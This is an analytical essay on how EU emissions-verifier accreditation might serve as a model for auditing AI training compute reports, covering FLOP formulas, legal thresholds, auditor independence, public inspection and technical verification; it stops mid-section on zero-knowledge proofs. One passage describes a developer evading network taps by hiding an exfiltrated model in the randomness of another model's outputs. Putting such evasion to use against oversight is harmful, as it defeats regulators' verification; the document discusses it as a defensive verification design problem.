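# Accreditation and competence rules for auditors of AI training compute, drawn from the EU's emissions verifiers

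## Compute reports and the EU system for verifying emissions reports

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and three US states use it to decide which models and developers fall under their strictest AI rules, so the figure a developer reports has legal consequences. A compute report is a developer's statement of this figure, together with the data and method behind it. Developers currently calculate the figure themselves, and there is no recognised profession of auditors to check it.

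The EU's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, also relies on figures that companies report about themselves. It makes power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies pay for the greenhouse gases they report emitting, and private firms called verifiers check the reports every year. Detailed rules govern what a verifier's staff must know, when they must visit a site, which clients they may take and how much error they may accept. How many of these rules would work for compute reports depends first on what compute and emissions figures measure and how companies arrive at them.

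### How developers estimate training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of such numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, treats everything else as small enough to leave out of an estimate. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 38 followed by 24 zeros.

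Nobody tallies these operations one by one. Developers estimate the total in one of two ways, both of which appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The hardware-based way starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs), L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reached. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

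One worked example from the European Commission (2025) concerns an image-generating model whose developer had disclosed 200,000 GPU-hours on a chip with a peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives roughly 10^23 FLOP. The same run comes to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP at 20% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10^23 at 60%, so an auditor who confirmed the GPU-hours and the chip model exactly would still face a threefold range without utilisation records.

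The parameter-based way starts from the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, P counts only the active ones.

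For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives the 3.8 × 10^25 above. In Erben and colleagues' comparison, a more careful calculation that includes the extra work of handling long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The hardware formula provides a rough check on both figures. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is believable because large training runs tend to last two to four months. A developer who wanted to understate the total would have to falsify the inputs to both formulas and keep them consistent.

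Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based formula for regulation, mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less of a developer's design. Its weakness is that it cannot distinguish operations by purpose. When several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each one's utilisation separately.

That weakness matters because not all compute counts under the law. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute behind all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a separate "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. Erben and colleagues would also leave out artificial training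 data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists it among the things to include. Two competent people could therefore agree on every entry in the same logs and still report different totals, so a compute auditor would have to check which entries the developer counted as well as whether it added them up correctly.

### What the figure triggers in law

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 51* page, text as amended in July 2026), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

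Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information needed to show this. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The duty can begin before training ends because, according to the Act's reasoning on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, training takes considerable planning and developers set aside the compute in advance.

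This arrangement leaves a gap. A developer whose own estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission may never see the calculation that put the model below the threshold. It can still designate the model, but only if it finds out about it by other means. Checking the reports that do arrive will not necessarily reveal an undeclared run, meaning a training run that should appear in a compute report but does not.

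The Commission can change the threshold, but whether it will is unsettled. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models that also use a compute threshold. California's law, SB 53, applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. It includes later fine-tuning in the total and counts both integer and floating-point operations. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In these states, the heaviest duties fall only on developers that also have more than $500 million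 in yearly revenue.

None of these laws requires developers to hire someone to check their compute figures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the EU rules, like those of California and New York, rely largely on developers' own disclosures. Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check. From 2028, its largest developers must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the Act, and any recount of computing operations would be incidental at most.

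The European Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and it may ask to see the documents (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). If they are insufficient, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, may evaluate the model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to help (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The detailed procedure has been in force since 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, became available on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

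All of this is at the Commission's discretion and starts from suspicion or curiosity about a particular model. Evaluating the finished model is also a poor way to find out how much compute was used to train it. Experts with full access to the model could count its parameters, but they would still need records to learn how many tokens it processed in training or how long the chips ran.

### A factory's year in the EU ETS

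In the EU emissions system, by contrast, verifiers check reports every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. For example, a hypothetical glassworks melts sand, soda ash and limestone in a gas-fired furnace. Burning the gas releases carbon dioxide, and so do the soda ash and limestone as they melt.

Before the year begins, the works needs a monitoring plan approved by the competent authority, the public agency that runs the system in that country or region. The plan sets out which meter measures the gas, who calibrates it, how a laboratory tests the raw materials and where the records go. The operator cannot make a significant change to its method during the year without the authority's approval, so the two argue about how to measure before anyone knows the result.

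The works then meters the gas it burns over the calendar year. Suppose that gas has an energy content of 1,000 terajoules. Each terajoule of natural gas releases about 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives 56,100 tonnes. The raw materials add another 9,000 tonnes, so the annual emissions report states 65,100 tonnes. Like the compute figure, this total is calculated from a few measured quantities, not measured directly at the chimney.

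The next step is verification, which covers everything a verifier does to issue its report on the operator's figures. The glassworks chooses and pays the verifier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the rules. Before signing a contract, the verifier must assess the risks of the job, decide whether it has competent people for this particular plant, and estimate how long the work will take. The contract must allow for extra paid time in case the plant's data turn out to be more complicated than expected.

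A lead auditor directs the team and is responsible for its work. The team might compare the meter readings with the gas supplier's invoices, trace a sample of figures from the furnace hall to the final spreadsheet, and check that staff followed the monitoring plan. The regulation requires "professional scepticism", meaning that the team should plan its work on the assumption that the report could be materially wrong. The verifier must also be independent of both the operator and the authority. If it finds that the plant is breaking the monitoring rules, it must report this even if the authority approved the plan that contains the fault.

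Suppose a clerk leaves out the gas for August, which accounts for 4,675 tonnes, a twelfth of the year's total. This is a misstatement, meaning an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data beyond the measurement uncertainty that the rules permit. It would save the works about €330,000 at an illustrative price of €70 a tonne, and the report would look much the same whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. Misstatements are material if, alone or together, they exceed a size called the materiality level. A smaller misstatement is also material if it could affect how the authority treats the report.

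If the operator corrects the figure and the verifier finds no other significant problems, the verifier states with reasonable assurance that the report is free from material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, stated positively. Other audits sometimes give only limited assurance, a lower level stated negatively, in which the auditor reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest a material misstatement.

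The works submits its verified report to the competent authority by 31 March. By 30 September, nine months into the next cycle, it must surrender 65,100 allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne, to match the reported total. It may have received some of them free and bought the rest at auction or from other companies. An operator that surrenders too few pays a penalty for each missing tonne and still owes the allowances. Nine countries imposed such penalties on 31 installations for 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a statistical annex to its yearly report on the carbon market.

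Verifiers are themselves overseen through accreditation, the formal attestation that a verifier is competent and impartial for specified kinds of work. In each country, a single national accreditation body grants accreditation and supervises the firms that hold it. Accreditation bodies from other countries assess that body through regular peer evaluation. The table compares this system with the EU's present arrangements for training compute.

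| Task | Emissions | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the figure | Operator of the plant | Developer |
| Approves the method beforehand | Competent authority | Nobody; the developer picks a method it judges accurate enough |
| Checks the figure | Verifier, every year | Nobody as a matter of course; the Commission may ask for documents |
| Attests that the checker is competent | National accreditation body | Nobody |
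| Assesses the attesting body | Other national accreditation bodies | Nobody |
| Receives the figure and enforces the rules | Competent authority | European Commission, through its AI Office |

The empty rows would take some time to fill. ETS accreditation rests partly on harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. As of October 2026, the Commission had made no such request for general-purpose AI models, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

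### Differences between a furnace and a training run

The ETS covered 8,704 power and industrial installations in 2024, and national bodies had accredited 94 verifiers, or about one for every 93 installations. Most installations are small, with 71% emitting less than 50,000 tonnes a year. Large training runs are far fewer. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross the EU threshold, but the number is uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the cumulative count for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The number also depends on the political choice of whether to raise the threshold, because they estimate that the compute behind leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so more models will cross a fixed threshold each year. A few dozen runs a year would provide work for only a handful of audit firms, and each auditor would have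 few cases to learn from.

A glassworks also reports every year, so its verifier can compare this year's gas use with last year's, ask why fuel use fell while glass output rose, and check twelve months later whether the operator fixed a faulty meter. A training run happens once, and when it ends the chips move to other work. The developer's next run may use a different number of chips, a new design and another mix of techniques, so a large jump in total compute would be normal and a comparison with the previous model would prove little. Emissions verifiers examine a year that is over, whereas the first compute figure to reach the Commission may be a forecast. Someone would have to check the forecast, then check the actual figure after the run.

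A factory's gas use is also recorded by the supplier that sold the gas and the pipeline operator that metered it, and both have their own reasons to count correctly. The evidence for training compute consists mostly of logs that the developer's own machines write and its own staff store. Even honest logs can be unwieldy, since some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip, which would greatly reduce paperwork but also give an auditor less to test.

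The contrast is weaker where a developer rents its chips. A cloud company that bills for GPU-hours is in much the same position as the gas supplier, and Erben and colleagues think that such companies could help to confirm rough totals. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside company billing it for GPU-hours. An undeclared training run is also much easier to hide among legitimate work than a second glass furnace would be, because the same chips can train models and answer customers' questions, while a furnace does little except melt glass.

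The two cases also differ in how much information is public. The EU publishes the verified emissions of each installation, so competitors, journalists and researchers can look for figures that seem wrong. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it has to respect trade secrets, and Article 52 does not require the list to show each model's training compute. The parameter-based formula uses a model's size and the amount of training data, which are among the details developers guard most closely. Utilisation rates are usually less sensitive, though they may be confidential too. If a compute auditor made a mistake, few people outside the developer and the regulator would be able to notice.

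## The case for accredited private auditors

The argument for private auditors starts from this secrecy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that AI developers have good reasons to keep much of their work confidential, and conclude that independent experts should examine it on everyone else's behalf. Their paper is the fullest statement of this view, and it comes partly from people who would do the auditing. The authors' employers include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Not every author endorses every claim.

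### What an auditor could do that publication cannot

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and the paper's example is a training compute figure. Evaluation is more open-ended, and might involve finding out how much a model could help someone planning a cyberattack.

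Brundage and colleagues want developers to publish more, but they think publication alone would not be enough. Some of the most dangerous systems may never be released, so outsiders cannot test them. A detailed public account of a model's weaknesses would help people who want to exploit them. Much of the other information means little without an expert to interpret it. An auditor can read the confidential version of a report and tell the public whether the published one is fair. METR did roughly this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, reviewing an unredacted copy so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A compute auditor could likewise check a model's size and the amount of its training data in confidence, and publish only a verdict on the total training compute.

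Brundage and colleagues also do not want to rely on developers' internal checks. They point to Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, under authority delegated by the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Among the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Staff who calculate an AI developer's training compute could face similar pressure when a slightly lower figure would exempt their employer from a set of legal duties.

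Government inspectors could also see confidential material. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists, given what the private sector pays, or adapt as fast as the technology changes. They also think that spreading the work among private firms would prevent any single institution from controlling the oversight of AI and make politically motivated investigations less likely. They want a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", in which governments set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligence.

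Auditors with several clients can also compare them, spot patterns that no single company would see and pass on good practice. Brundage and colleagues make this point about safety measures, but it would also apply to compute. An auditor who had seen utilisation records from four or five developers would have some idea whether a claim of 25% on a new cluster was plausible. A new cluster has no earlier year for comparison, so other developers' records may be the best benchmark available.

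### The profession they want to build

Outsiders already test AI models, but at the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues found that this testing fell well short of an audit. Like ordinary customers, most evaluators could send a model questions and read its answers, but they rarely if ever saw training data or detailed training records. They often had only days, and seldom more than a few weeks, and developers sometimes changed the model during testing. Contracts were confidential and negotiated case by case, and some developers did not name their evaluators. Because developers took part voluntarily, an evaluator who hoped for early access to the next model had a reason to judge the current one leniently.

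The paper identifies another gap directly relevant to compute. Evaluators mostly measure what models can do and seldom confirm what companies say, partly because companies say little that is specific enough to confirm. A compute report is a better subject for verification than most of what AI developers publish, because a claim that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is either about right or not, while a claim that safeguards are "effective" is almost impossible to disprove.

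To close these gaps, Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing profession of companies and non-profits, including specialist AI evaluators, law firms, accountants and security testers. A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and bring in specialists where needed. An accreditation programme would certify basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and offer extra endorsements for specialities. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and rules on shareholdings and job moves would limit conflicts of interest.

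An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the private auditors. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States set up after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would write standards subject to government approval, inspect auditors' work, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusion holds. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove them.

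Some evidence supports the training and accreditation part of this plan. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design third-party AI audits, cites a randomised trial in which training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. It also warns that, without common standards, companies shop around for auditors they like. It finds the evidence on government licensing much more mixed and prefers accreditation through a professional organisation. The EU's emissions system, with its national accreditation bodies, is closer to public control than either paper's first choice.

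### How much of this covers compute

Compute is a small part of *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's computing hardware as well as its AI systems and management. Auditors should know how many chips the company has and what it uses them for, since an unannounced training run could matter more for safety than the product on sale. A company that cannot account for its chips may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. Auditors might request records such as allocation logs, training-run records and a comparison of declared with logged compute.

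In a footnote, however, the paper withdraws much of this, explaining that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust in less demanding audits. Those are the only audits the paper considers feasible so far. If developers and governments adopted the proposal as it stands, auditors might spend months examining a model's behaviour without checking the compute figure that brought the model under the law.

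That seems too pessimistic for a declared training run. Much of the difficulty is in proving that a company has no undeclared runs, which requires an account of every chip it controls. An auditor could test the total reported for one declared run against its logs and the cloud company's bills without knowing what the developer's other chips were doing. Brundage and colleagues do not separate the two tasks in this way, but a scheme for compute auditors would have to.

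In an appendix, they also give the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as an example of a measure that can go wrong. Since lawmakers first chose this measure, later training by trial and error has become more important, and so has the compute a model uses when it answers questions. The proposed endorsements for auditors range from biosecurity to information security, but none covers measuring compute. Anyone setting up compute auditors could copy the institutions described in this paper but would need another source for the measurement methods.

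### Using the standards accountants already have

Other supporters of private auditors think a new profession is unnecessary. Shea Brown of BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, worries that AI specialists are reinventing rules on independence, evidence and reporting that the assurance profession worked out decades ago. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) proposes starting from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has US standards that Brown calls "substantively equivalent".

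ISAE 3000 distinguishes five roles. In a compute audit, the developer would be the responsible party and probably also the measurer, who calculates the figure. The auditor would be the practitioner, who gives an independent opinion on it. The European Commission would be the main intended user. The engaging party commissions the audit. Under the standard, this can be the developer, the regulator or somebody else, so a regulator could hire the auditor directly.

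The standard also requires suitable criteria for checking the claim, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In Brown's example, an auditor cannot audit the statement that a hiring algorithm is fair, but can check whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, auditors at the Big Four accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks and followed its own policies. But they struggled to judge how the recommendation and moderation algorithms behaved, because nobody had written adequate criteria and each firm had to devise its own from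 the text of the law.

This testimony comes from an interested party, since BABL AI lobbied the Commission to take this approach and sells its own certification for AI auditors. The big accounting firms, which already work to these standards, would presumably gain too. Brown says the framework "held" but does not say how many errors the audits found or whether platforms changed anything as a result.

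Even so, the argument is stronger for compute than for AI in general. Brown lists three things that ISAE 3000 cannot supply: criteria for technical claims, guidance on systems whose outputs vary, and people trained in both auditing and AI. For compute, the Commission's guidelines already provide two formulas and a general rule on what to count. Variable outputs are not a problem, because a finished training run used a fixed number of operations, however much the model's outputs vary afterwards. The shortage of trained people remains, as do gaps in the criteria for treating utilisation and artificial training data.

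Emissions verification already shares much of its vocabulary with general assurance standards, but EU lawmakers added a detailed regulation. Those standards would probably need a similar supplement for compute, setting out which logs to test and which operations to count.

### When credentials compete

Accreditation means little unless somebody stops it from becoming too easy to obtain. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) support AI audits but warn that competition between credentials could lower standards. They named two early programmes, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and an association of algorithmic auditors, and expected more to follow. An organisation that sells credentials earns more by certifying more people, so it has a reason to make its course shorter, cheaper and easier to pass. Auditors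 with the easier credential can then charge less than those with the harder one.

The number of credentials has since grown. Brown's 2026 list includes BABL AI's own certificate, the privacy association's and one from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors. Brown takes this growth as a sign that the field is maturing, while Faveri and colleagues would see in it the conditions for the race they describe. Neither offers evidence on whether training has become better or worse.

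Brundage and colleagues expect reputation to keep auditors honest, because an audit is of little use if nobody believes it. That may work where a developer wants to convince sceptical customers or insurers. The argument is less convincing for compute, because a developer whose total is just under a legal threshold needs a signature the regulator will accept, and customers are unlikely to care who signed. The race to the bottom therefore seems more likely in compute audits than in safety audits generally.

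Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials, and cite Canada's privacy law as a precedent. They then weaken the point by suggesting that governments could, at a minimum, require assessments without specifying what these should contain. That would not stop anyone from selling a quick, superficial audit. The EU's emissions rules are stricter because they specify what verifiers must check. Each country also has a single accreditation body, assessed by its peers abroad, which leaves less room for lenient accreditation.

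### Why emissions verification appeals as a model

Emissions trading is one case of a wider approach. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012), a law article, describes verifiers as generally private organisations accredited for the task by a government or a body it has approved. The emissions version is attractive for compute because the verifier's task is so narrow. The glassworks' verifier has to decide whether the figure of 65,100 tonnes is right, not whether the plant is well run or its climate policy is adequate. An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would have to assess misuse, accidents, information security and users' emotional dependence on chatbots, mostly without agreed standards.

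Emissions verifiers check a single physical quantity, so the law can state how large an error is acceptable. The work recurs every year, which lets firms plan their staffing and gives accreditation bodies regular chances to watch verifiers at work. The authority approves the measurement method in advance, so verifiers, unlike the auditors of online platforms, do not have to invent their own criteria.

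Training compute is also a single quantity, but yearly checks and methods approved in advance would require legislation. Confidentiality may be less of an obstacle than in other AI audits. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify compute use without seeing a model's design or training data. This is true of the raw total, but to decide which operations count towards the legal threshold, an auditor would also need to know what each job was for, and developers may guard that more closely.

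Nobody appears to have proposed accrediting compute auditors on the model of the EU's emissions verifiers. The nearest proposals concern US export controls on AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that cloud companies could calculate how many FLOP they supply to each large customer, using the European Commission's hardware-based formula. The companies would compare the result with billed hours and report it twice a year, either to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, or to auditors accredited by BIS. They would also have to share information with each other, because customers could otherwise evade a limit by splitting their work among several companies. Avellar and Grunewald drew on ideas from nuclear safeguards and finance, and they rate the method's effectiveness as medium.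 They say little about how an auditor would test a cloud company's calculation.

Aarne and Grunewald's companion proposal, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), is closer in structure to the emissions system. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a private audit firm accredited by BIS, and BIS would approve the firm's audit plan in advance. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and start-ups could apply for accreditation. For AI chips, the auditors would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, and BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run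 the programme.

Those figures work out to roughly $3,000 per inspection, which is plausible for counting servers but probably far too low for reconstructing a training run from its logs. The two proposals also omit US developers that train models domestically on their own chips, with no export licence and no cloud bill, which is the case where an outside check on compute reports would matter most.

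## The cases for public inspectors and for technical verification

A private auditor would depend on the developer for both evidence and income. Some critics of private auditing therefore want public officials to do at least part of the work, because officials have legal powers and don't need to keep clients. Others doubt that any auditor, public or private, can catch a determined cheat by reading documents, so they want evidence from the machines that did the training.

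### Who audits in nine other industries

The fullest argument for public auditing comes from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes in other industries to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. Eight were American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, risk monitoring of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

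The study divided every audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For each regime, it recorded who carried out each step: a public body, a publicly appointed auditor, an auditor chosen by the company or the company's own staff. In aviation, public officials take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

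Stein and colleagues then scored each industry on conditions that might explain the difference. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how severely outsiders could be harmed, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also scored market concentration, the expertise auditors need, and public attention. The scores rest on rough proxies, such as salaries for expertise and the number of Google News results for public attention. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. Concentration matters because it keeps the number of audits small enough for a public body to handle.

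The comparison shows who audits, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness or establish causes. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions. Aviation is an awkward case for that assumption because it ranks near the top for public involvement, yet Boeing's own staff had come to certify most of the 737 MAX. The score for advanced AI is also uncertain. Averaged across all the conditions on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), it could be anywhere from 1.7, a little above company accounts at 1.43, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66.

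From these cases they derive a three-step rule for deciding who should audit AI:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or uncertain, the claims costly to verify or the information sensitive, a public body should do the audit or appoint someone to do it. Companies should choose their own auditors only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Large numbers of audits that need no sensitive information favour private firms.
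3. Pick the type of auditor that fits the answers.

Applying the rule to AI, they divide the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight would review management systems and most security arrangements, and run simple benchmark tests.

Stein and colleagues also suggest that a public body could keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies and appoint them to audits that match their expertise. Public money and industry fees would pay for the system. Auditors would still want repeat work, but the regulator would assign it, so they would gain nothing by going easy on the company. Stein and colleagues warn that public appointment does not guarantee independence. Many publicly appointed auditors today have conflicts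 of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

### What the rule implies for compute reports

Stein and colleagues mention audits of computing resources as an emerging type but do not apply their rule to them, so any conclusion about how the rule applies to compute audits is an inference.

A wrong compute figure harms nobody directly, though it could let a risky model escape legal requirements meant to cover it. The arithmetic is well understood. The logs may contain trade secrets, but leaking them would be less dangerous than leaking a list of the model's weaknesses. In these respects, a compute audit resembles the reviews of management systems that Stein and colleagues would leave to private firms. But nobody has standardised the procedure yet, and auditors would still have to decide which operations count. Until that changes, compute audits do not meet the condition for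 letting developers choose their own auditors.

The small number of audits is a stronger argument for public inspectors. Checking thousands of installations every year would take a large public agency, which is a practical reason for the EU's emissions system to use private verifiers. With a few dozen large training runs a year, a team inside the European Commission's AI Office could examine every report. The Commission can already demand the documents, and nobody would have to create a market for auditors first.

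A pool of publicly appointed auditors is probably the closest fit. Outside experts would collect the evidence and the AI Office would judge it. The Office might take over the whole audit when a compute total falls just below the threshold. Once the method had settled, the same rule would let developers choose their own auditors. Stein and colleagues describe a similar progression in several industries, including aviation and health care. Public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines, after which private auditors could take over some of the work.

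Staffing is the weak point of public inspection. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 people auditing aviation and 1,200 auditing medical devices at US public bodies, but fewer than 30 for radio devices, where these bodies only oversee private auditors. Scaling such numbers to the AI industry's revenue, they estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of public AI auditors. They call the estimate rough, and auditing compute reports alone would take far fewer people. Even so, developers want to hire the same people who can read a training log, and Brundage and colleagues' doubts about government salaries apply even to a team of ten.

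### Evidence from the machines

Public inspectors could demand records, but the developer's own systems would still produce them, and they could be false. A developer willing to forge one record could forge others to match it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists human-led audits as one of four routes to verification and notes that they require some access and trust. The other three are software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

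One group of proposals relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would convert each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string that changes if even one digit of the data changes and that nobody can use to reconstruct the data. The auditor would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data.

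Perhaps months later, the auditor would pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. If the developer had altered or lost the data, the hashes would not match. If they did match, the recorded computation would be re-run to check whether it gave the recorded output. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes doing this on isolated machines inside the developer's own data centre, so that the auditor would learn little more than whether the sample had passed.

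Random selection keeps the work manageable. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, an auditor would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handled.

To test a compute report, an auditor could re-run a sample of training steps, confirm how many operations each takes and multiply by the number of steps. Chips often redo operations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The parameter-based formula omits these repeated operations, so an auditor who compared its result with the chips' activity could mistake an honest report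 for a false one.

Network taps look cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the data centre's own. But the device has not yet passed a hardware test. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing network equipment that works at such speeds.

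A bigger problem for compute reports is that the device is designed for data centres that answer customers' requests. In training, most of the traffic runs between chips inside the building, where taps at the boundary cannot pick it up. Taps on the internal links would receive far more data, and Cankaya thinks they would probably have to sample it at random.

A developer could also evade taps at the boundary by secretly training a second model and smuggling it out hidden in the slight randomness of another model's answers. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They describe possible countermeasures, mainly making the answers exactly reproducible, but these need more work.

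Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the whole field in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, network taps and sensors that measure power use. They think determined states could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work make up the other three layers, and these could start sooner because they need little new technology.

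### Proving a total without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that a training run stayed within a declared number of operations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a method that works roughly as follows:

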